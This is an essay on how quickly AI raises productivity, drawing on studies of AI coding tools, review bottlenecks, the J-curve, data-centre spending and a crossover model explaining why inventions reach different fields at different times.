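Software development is the best place to test the argument, because the tools, the product and its distribution are all digital. Any delay that remains there can't be due to machines or buildings.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, rather than with current non-users, because many of them may use AI privately.

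The study covers three generations of tools. *Autocomplete* suggests code as the developer types. The first *agents* write and edit code as the developer watches, and newer agents work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
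| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent, and supervised agents raised them by another 20 percent. On these rounded figures, autonomous agents added many commits but almost no releases.

Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the work of checking it. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and people do the same amount of work as before at the next. With that elasticity, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

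$$\left(\theta A^{-3} + 1 - \theta\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $\theta$ measures how much of a small gain passes through. If $\theta$ is 0.5, a 1 percent gain at one stage raises output at the next by 0.5 percent. Doubling the amount of code would then raise the next stage's output by 21 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by 26 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code could not raise it by more than 26 percent.

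This calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that people don't move from writing code to reviewing it. The count of releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more. However, Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had multiplied in four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. People have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if the new ones were better. Still, a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience, which suggests that many were not worth much.

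The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) helps fill that gap by following 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

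He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output hardly moved when the officer announced the goal. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience and doubled after about nine months. The company reached its target only in the tenth month.

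New models arrived during the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which programmers regarded as a large advance. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after that release and reached about 90 percent. But developers at the company took up each model some time after its release. Output did not visibly jump when a model came out, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effects on it.

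The gain was also larger in code repositories that the company had created since 2022, and barely present in older ones. The company's core program dates from 2012. Old software may hold back AI much as old factories held back the electric motor, because nobody organised it for the new tool and replacing it is expensive. New repositories may also contain easier work, which could explain the difference.

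Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the model of Demirer and colleagues predicts. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The company responded by using AI for reviewing too, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review. Developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often, so the company seems to have relieved the bottleneck without obvious harm. But human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and some faults take more than a few months to appear.

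These results show what is possible in favourable conditions. The developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't establish the exact size of its effect. They regard the company's gain as an upper bound on what a typical firm would achieve. A target can also tempt people to inflate the number they are judged on, though the extra pull requests were larger than before. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. Both papers cite a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI.

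Higher output doesn't necessarily lead to higher profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of firms that see any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37 percent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier McKinsey finding that more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profit. The two findings are worded differently, so comparing them doesn't show that the share of firms with gains has doubled.

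Profit is an imperfect test, because firms that all adopt the same tool may compete by cutting prices, so that customers get the savings and no firm earns more. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worse case in law and scientific research, where rivals use their gains to outdo one another and society benefits little.

### Spending that the statistics miss

Poor early results can also come from the way statisticians measure output. Before a firm benefits from a new technology, it has to train its staff, clean up its data and redesign its work. These are investments, but output statistics mostly leave them out. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described as the J-curve.

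An imaginary firm with 100 workers assigns 20 of them to redesign its work around AI in the second year and 10 in the third.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Workers producing | Output per producing worker | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Measured productivity drops by 20 percent in the second year, though everyone is as busy as before. Statisticians would record no drop if they counted the redesign as output worth what it cost. Measured productivity then grows by 56 percent between years 2 and 4, which overstates the gain, because the redesign made workers only 25 percent more productive.

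The J-curve is a plausible explanation for weak early figures, but it can also be used to excuse failure. A firm that wasted its money on AI would look just like this one in the second year. We need separate evidence that firms are building up something useful. Some of the best available is the growth in output with each developer's experience, though that company's output rose from the start, with no dip. The 19 percent slowdown in the randomised trial could be the bottom of a J-curve, or the tools may not have suited the work.

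### Data centres, chips and power

AI's suppliers need a great deal of new equipment, even though its users don't. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the largest cloud companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending. Tom's Hardware later put the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77 percent in a year.

Customers who use AI models over the internet rely on their suppliers' equipment, much as factories did once they bought current from utilities instead of running their own engines. A few large suppliers can replace their equipment sooner than millions of customers could replace theirs, which removes much of the old delay. But all the customers share the suppliers' capacity, and although a new model can be released to everyone overnight, adding the chips to run it takes longer.

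Better chips are an embodied technology in the strict sense, because only companies that buy the new chips get the improvement. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell design of 2024 roughly quadrupled the amount of text a language model can produce per second for about the same power. This gain matters most for agents, which take many steps and reprocess much of the same text at each one. Baily and colleagues say that the cost of running models, more than the cost of training them, now limits the adoption of agents.

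A data centre takes a year or two to build, according to Amodei, so an AI company has to order capacity before it knows how much customers will want. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but if it grew fivefold a year it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if he bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and revenue reached only $800 billion.

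He therefore buys less than he would if he knew that customers would adopt AI quickly. Slow adoption and slow construction can reinforce each other, because doubts about customers reduce equipment orders, and the resulting shortage holds customers back. Baily and colleagues (in the 2025 version) also list AI's "colossal" energy requirements among the possible obstacles. These limits affect how widely people can use AI more than how capable the best model is, since setting a benchmark record takes only enough chips to train and test one system.

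### Whether AI can do the inventing

Instant delivery would matter much more if AI could also do the redesign that each field needs. Baily and colleagues describe three kinds of invention. A light bulb raises productivity until everyone has one, while the users of a dynamo go on to make further inventions. A microscope makes research itself more efficient, which they call an "invention in the method of invention". They argue that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They reported "substantial evidence" for this in the 2025 version of their paper but only "suggestive evidence" in the 2026 version.

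Some of the further inventing has already been quick and cheap. ChatGPT was a complementary invention because it added a chat interface to a kind of model that people had previously used through programming or a specialised website. Agents now write much of the code that connects AI to other software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra pull requests tended to be for new features and bug fixes, but the gain took months of practice to build up and barely extended to the old code.

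Any reduction in delay should be clearest at AI laboratories. The AI Futures Project argues that the usual delays mostly disappear there because the laboratories face little regulation, have very skilled staff and start using their own models immediately. It expects this to start a loop in which each model helps to build a better one.

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI's role in research is growing quickly. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent overall, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. By August, according to an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Leading a task under human supervision doesn't mean finishing it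 sooner, so the 26 percent doesn't measure a speed-up.

The other steps in research limit how much time faster coding can save. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the remaining 70 percent still takes as long as before, and the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Amodei cites it, and he expects the gain to compound as Anthropic removes the remaining obstacles one by one.

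Patel objected that if AI were already speeding up research so much, the company with the best coding model should pull ahead, yet the leading companies keep overtaking one another. Amodei answered that the advantage was still small and that rivals use Anthropic's models too. When Patel raised the randomised trial in which developers felt faster but were slower, Amodei said Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to make that kind of mistake. That pressure gives Anthropic a reason to care whether its tools help, but it isn't evidence that they do. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before is better evidence, though it can't show how much of the change is due to AI.

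Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loop would change their conclusion even if it worked. They argue that many of the limits on powerful AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could overcome the outside limits too, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. That depends on abilities nobody has yet observed. On present evidence, AI is most likely to shorten the further inventing where the work is new code that a machine can test, and least likely to do so where people must agree on who is responsible for a mistake.

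## Why one invention reaches different fields at different times

An invention can be useful in one field decades before it is useful in another. A field adopts the invention once it does the field's job better than the old method and people have made whatever else the field needs to use it, and the timing of both depends on the field.

### The cases side by side

Most dates below are first practical uses. The electric motor's dates are roughly when electric power became cheaper than steam, and the language models' dates are when progress on tests sped up. The rows on the diesel engine and on machine tools, which cut and shape metal, come from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2021 Oxford thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*.

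| Invention | First major field | Last major field so far | Spread in years | What the trends did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved machine tools | Sewing machines, about 1880 | Cars, about 1910 | 30 | Not measured |
| Electric motor | Small workshops, about 1891 | Large factories, about 1917 | 26 | Productivity bent upwards after 1919 |
| Diesel engine | Submarines, 1904 | Passenger cars, 1970s | about 70 | Not measured |
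| Transistor | Hearing aids, 1952 | Telephone exchanges, 1965 | 13 | Cost of computing stayed on trend |
| Integrated circuit | – | – | – | Chip prices bent in the mid-1990s, clock rates stalled around 2005 |
| Laser | Eye surgery, 1961 | Chip-making, 2018–19 | 57 | Measurement of the speed of light jumped about 25 years |
| Laser light in glass fibre | Telephone lines on land, 1980 | Atlantic cable, 1988 | 8 | Progress bent upwards without a jump |
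| Large language models | Programming and mathematics, 2024 | Not yet known | – | Scores bent upwards in 2024 |

None of these inventions is known to have caused large jumps in several unrelated fields within a few years. The spreads are rough because they depend on when the list stops. If it stopped in 1974, the laser's spread would be 13 years, from eye surgery to the supermarket checkout, the same as the transistor's. The laser's spread is now 57 years, partly because engineers have had more time to find uses for it. The two fibre dates are also for two routes within one field. The integrated circuit has no dates because many of its first buyers already used transistors and bought it as a cheaper way to get more transistors.

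### Why falling costs bring in fields one after another

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), the working paper behind their 1995 article, uses electronics to explain the order in which an invention reaches different fields. Many machines work through a series of steps that a circuit could imitate with binary logic, in which every signal is either on or off. In a clock, for example, a chain of identical circuits can replace the gears. Each circuit halves the number of pulses per second, so fifteen of them would reduce 32,768 pulses a second to one.

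Building a clock from circuits takes many more parts than building one from gears, so it makes sense only when circuits are tiny and cost next to nothing. Someone who needs very fast arithmetic will pay far more for the same circuits, so computers used them long before clocks did. As prices fell, circuits became worthwhile for one group of products after another.

### The crossover model

A short calculation gives the date for each field. Suppose that $t$ years after its invention, the new technology performs at a level of $q e^{gt}$ on the measure a field cares about. The field's old technology performs at $b_i e^{h_i t}$. Here $q$ and $b_i$ are the starting levels, and $g$ and $h_i$ are the yearly rates of improvement. The new technology catches up when the two are equal:

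$$t_i = \frac{\ln(b_i/q)}{g - h_i}$$

The numerator is the old technology's head start, and the denominator is how fast the new one closes the gap. If the old technology improves at least as fast as the new one, the new one never catches up.

Until the crossover, the old technology holds the field's record. The two technologies are equally good on the crossover date, so the record bends without jumping, and its growth rate changes from $h_i$ to $g$.

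For the record to jump, the new technology has to be well ahead when the field first uses it. This can happen if a second requirement keeps it out for a while, as limited range kept aeroplanes out of the Atlantic speed record. If the field first uses the technology at a later date $T_i$, the size of the jump, in years of progress at the old rate, is

$$\frac{(g - h_i)(T_i - t_i)}{h_i}$$

In the 16 years between the aeroplane's crossover and the first non-stop Atlantic flight, aeroplane speeds grew by roughly 9 percent a year and liner speeds by a little over 1 percent. The formula therefore gives a jump of roughly a century, about the same as the estimate from the crossing records if their trend was exponential. A record can also jump without such a delay if the first working version is already much better than the old technology, as the Atlantic telegraph was for short messages.

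### An example with three fields

Suppose an invention could be useful in fields A, B and C, where the old technology starts out 10, 100 and 10,000 times better, respectively. The closing speed $g - h_i$ is 0.35 a year in all three, close to the rate at which computing became cheaper in 1965–75. The invention then catches up with the old technology after 6.6 years in A, 13.2 in B and 26.3 in C.

If the closing speed is instead 2.3 a year, the new technology gains tenfold on the old one every year. The crossovers then come after 1, 2 and 4 years, so the spread between the first and last field falls from about 20 years to 3.

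People in each field also have to redesign their work, which takes 5 years in A, 1 in B and 10 in C. If they begin only at the crossover, the dates of first use are these:

| Field | Old technology's head start | Years of redesign | First use at 0.35 a year | First use at 2.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 times | 5 | 11.6 years | 6 years |
| B | 100 times | 1 | 14.2 years | 3 years |
| C | 10,000 times | 10 | 36.3 years | 14 years |
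| Spread | | | 24.7 years | 11 years |

The technology closes the gap more than six times as fast, but the spread falls by only a little over half. The order also changes, with B now benefiting before A. Which field comes first depends largely on the head start when improvement is slow, and on the length of the redesign when it is fast. Even if the technology improved infinitely fast, the spread could not fall below nine years, the difference between the longest and the shortest redesign.

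People can see a crossover coming and start work early. If everyone starts on the day of the invention, then at the slow rate all three fields finish redesigning before the crossover, and the spread is about 20 years. At the fast rate, A and C are still redesigning when the new technology overtakes the old one, and the spread is 8 years. Starting early therefore helps much less when the technology improves quickly.

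Fast improvement also makes jumps more likely. If redesign takes a fixed time, a technology that improves faster will be further ahead of the old one when a field starts to use it. During A's five years of redesign, the new technology pulls ahead by a factor of about 6 at the slow rate and about 100,000 at the fast one. The second figure is unrealistic because few real measures have room for a gain that large, but the lead would still be larger at the fast rate.

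The electric motor may still fit this pattern, even though redesigning factories took decades and productivity began to rise faster without a sudden jump. Each factory switched at its own time, and industry figures average over thousands of factories. One plant's output could have jumped in the year it moved to a new building, and the industry's figures would still have risen smoothly.

Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* presents a growth model in which sectors adopt a technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and a period of sustained growth follows. The paper uses the transistor to identify what distinguishes early adopters from late ones. If the sectors' cycles overlap, gains in one sector could hide another's costs in national statistics.

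### Checking the model

In *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), MIT engineers Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee tested a crossover model on the delivery of music and video. They compared the cost of sending a recording over the internet with the cost of mailing it on a disc, and expected people to start switching at about the time the internet became cheaper.

This case is unusually simple because a disc costs the same to post whether it holds a song or a film. The post's head start over the internet therefore depends only on how much data the recording contains. Benson and Magee calculated a crossover date for each of five kinds of recording. The last column below is a separate calculation, which assumes that the internet gained on the post at a constant 0.64 a year from 1992, a rate chosen to match their dates for the song and the high-definition film.

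| Recording | Data before compression (song = 1) | Crossover found by Benson and Magee | Crossover at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute song | 1 | 1992 | 1992 |
| One-hour album | 20 | 1998 | 1997 |
| Five-minute video clip | 580 | 2002 | 2002 |
| Film, standard definition | 10,500 | 2007 | 2006 |
| Film, high definition | 26,600 | 2008 | 2008 |

Only the dates for the album, the clip and the standard film really test the model, and it gets them right to within about a year. The model leaves out compression, which shrinks video more than sound, so the true closing speed was probably lower. Still, a steadily improving technology overtook the same rival on dates 16 years apart, depending on what people wanted to send.

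Whether people switch at the crossover is less certain. Online music passed 1 percent of all minutes of music distributed in 1999, a year after the album's crossover. Online video reached the same share in 2001, a year before the clip's crossover. But YouTube did not start until 2005, and Netflix announced streaming only in 2007. Benson and Magee conclude that performance and adoption are linked but that predictions from the link are not highly reliable. They had only two cases and already knew how both had turned out.

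The electric motor allows a rougher check. Small steam engines burned about 5.7 times as much coal per horsepower-hour as the largest ones, so electricity had to become about 5.7 times cheaper relative to steam to win over large factories after it had won over small workshops. This took about 26 years, which implies a closing speed of

$$\frac{\ln 5.7}{26} \approx 0.067$$

or about 7 percent a year. Nordhaus's figure for the fall in the price of electricity relative to wages, 6 percent a year, is close enough to make the model plausible, but part of the agreement is luck. Coal was only one of the costs of steam power, and steam may also have become cheaper relative to wages.

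Optical fibre fits the model's prediction about bends in a field's progress. Telephone companies began to install it when it was only modestly better than the best copper cable, and progress then sped up, as expected in a field that adopts a technology soon after the crossover.

New technologies catch up with old ones at such different speeds that wide spreads in adoption dates are to be expected. Benson and Magee cite improvement rates from 3.1 to 65 percent a year. If the old technology did not improve, a new one starting at a tenfold disadvantage would need about 75 years to catch up at the lowest rate and about five years at the highest.

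### Where the model fails

The model treats an invention as one thing that improves steadily, but several inventions often share a name. The ruby laser of 1960 could not have improved into the laser diode in a compact disc player. Engineers had to invent the diode separately, and it started from its own low level. Counting each device separately can greatly shrink the spread. Laser diodes reached telephone lines in 1980, compact discs in 1982 and barcode readers by 1985, a spread of five years. Some long delays remain, however. The carbon dioxide laser was cutting steel in 1967 and reached chipmaking about fifty years later.

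Some fields have no old technology to overtake, because the invention created the demand. CT scanners build images of the inside of the body by processing millions of measurements in a few seconds, which nobody could do before cheap computing. Even a simple digital watch was impossible in 1957, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg. For such products we can replace the old technology's level with the lowest performance anyone would pay for. The formula still works, but people usually learn that minimum only after the product has sold. Forecasts about existing products have the same problem. In 1990, someone who knew exactly how fast the internet would improve, but not whether customers wanted songs or films, could have been wrong by 16 years about when it would be good enough.

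Military buyers don't fit the model well either, because they often care about different things than other buyers and will pay much more. They were the main buyers of early transistors. Ding found that the French navy put a diesel engine in a submarine in 1904, eight years before the first ocean-going diesel ship made its maiden voyage. If the closing speed is 0.35 a year, a buyer who will pay ten times the usual price reaches the crossover 6.6 years earlier.

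These early orders also change when other fields adopt the invention. Transistors became cheaper as companies made more of them, so the military's purchases helped radio makers. The rate $g$ therefore depends partly on who buys first. The old technology's rate can change too. Competition from transistors led to better vacuum tubes, which delayed the crossover in some uses.

Some redesign work can serve many fields, although the example above assumed that each field does its own. According to Ding, this happened in the chemical industry in the 1920s, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to teach chemical processes as combinations of a few basic operations, such as condensing and crystallising, that many kinds of factories had in common. Food, glass and oil companies could then hire people with the same training. Germany had made over 85 percent of the world's synthetic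 dyes in 1913, but Ding argues that chemistry had its main effect on other industries only after chemical engineers had a common method. If many fields need the same missing piece, they can all start to benefit within a few years of its arrival, even if their crossovers were decades apart.

### Ding's account of slow diffusion

Ding mainly studies why some countries become richer than their rivals after a technological revolution. He argues that the gains from general-purpose technologies come late and appear in many industries at once. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that the potential adopters of such a technology include nearly every sector of the economy. The usual view in his field is instead that a country wins by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits early, before others can copy it.

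Ding uses electricity to distinguish a technology's first use from its spread. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and their first electric trams within nine years of one another. But by 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which was in second place. By 1913 it also had more than twice Germany's capacity to generate alternating current. Ding attributes such gaps largely to education and training, because a country needs many ordinary engineers to fit a new technology into every industry.

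Ding's theory covers the redesign years in the crossover model. A shortage of engineers would slow every field in a country at once, so the theory explains differences between countries better than differences between fields. It does little to explain why diesel engines reached ships in 1912 but became common in trucks only from the 1930s and in cars only from the 1970s, although Ding documents all three.

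Factory electrification supports Ding's view that the gains come late and are spread across many industries, since productivity growth sped up across nearly all of manufacturing in the 1920s. Computing supports it less well, because nearly half of the rise in American growth after 1995 came from the few industries that produced information technology, a pattern closer to the view that Ding rejects.

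Ding also estimates that earlier general-purpose technologies took at least four decades to raise the leading country's productivity. He dates the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, when deep learning took off. If AI matched the fastest of the earlier technologies, he says, it would take until around the 2050s to do the same, and he thinks its main benefits are unlikely to arrive before 2030. He acknowledges some evidence that the delay has been getting shorter.

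The four-decade figure depends heavily on the starting date. American productivity sped up in 1995, nearly fifty years after ENIAC but only 24 years after the first microprocessor. The same problem arises with AI. Ding says AI became an established field of research in the United States in the 1960s, but forty years from then ended in the 2000s, before deep learning had spread. His date of 2030 is more useful as a warning against expecting quick gains across a whole economy than as a forecast for any one field. A forecast for one field would depend on its old technology and how much it has to redesign.
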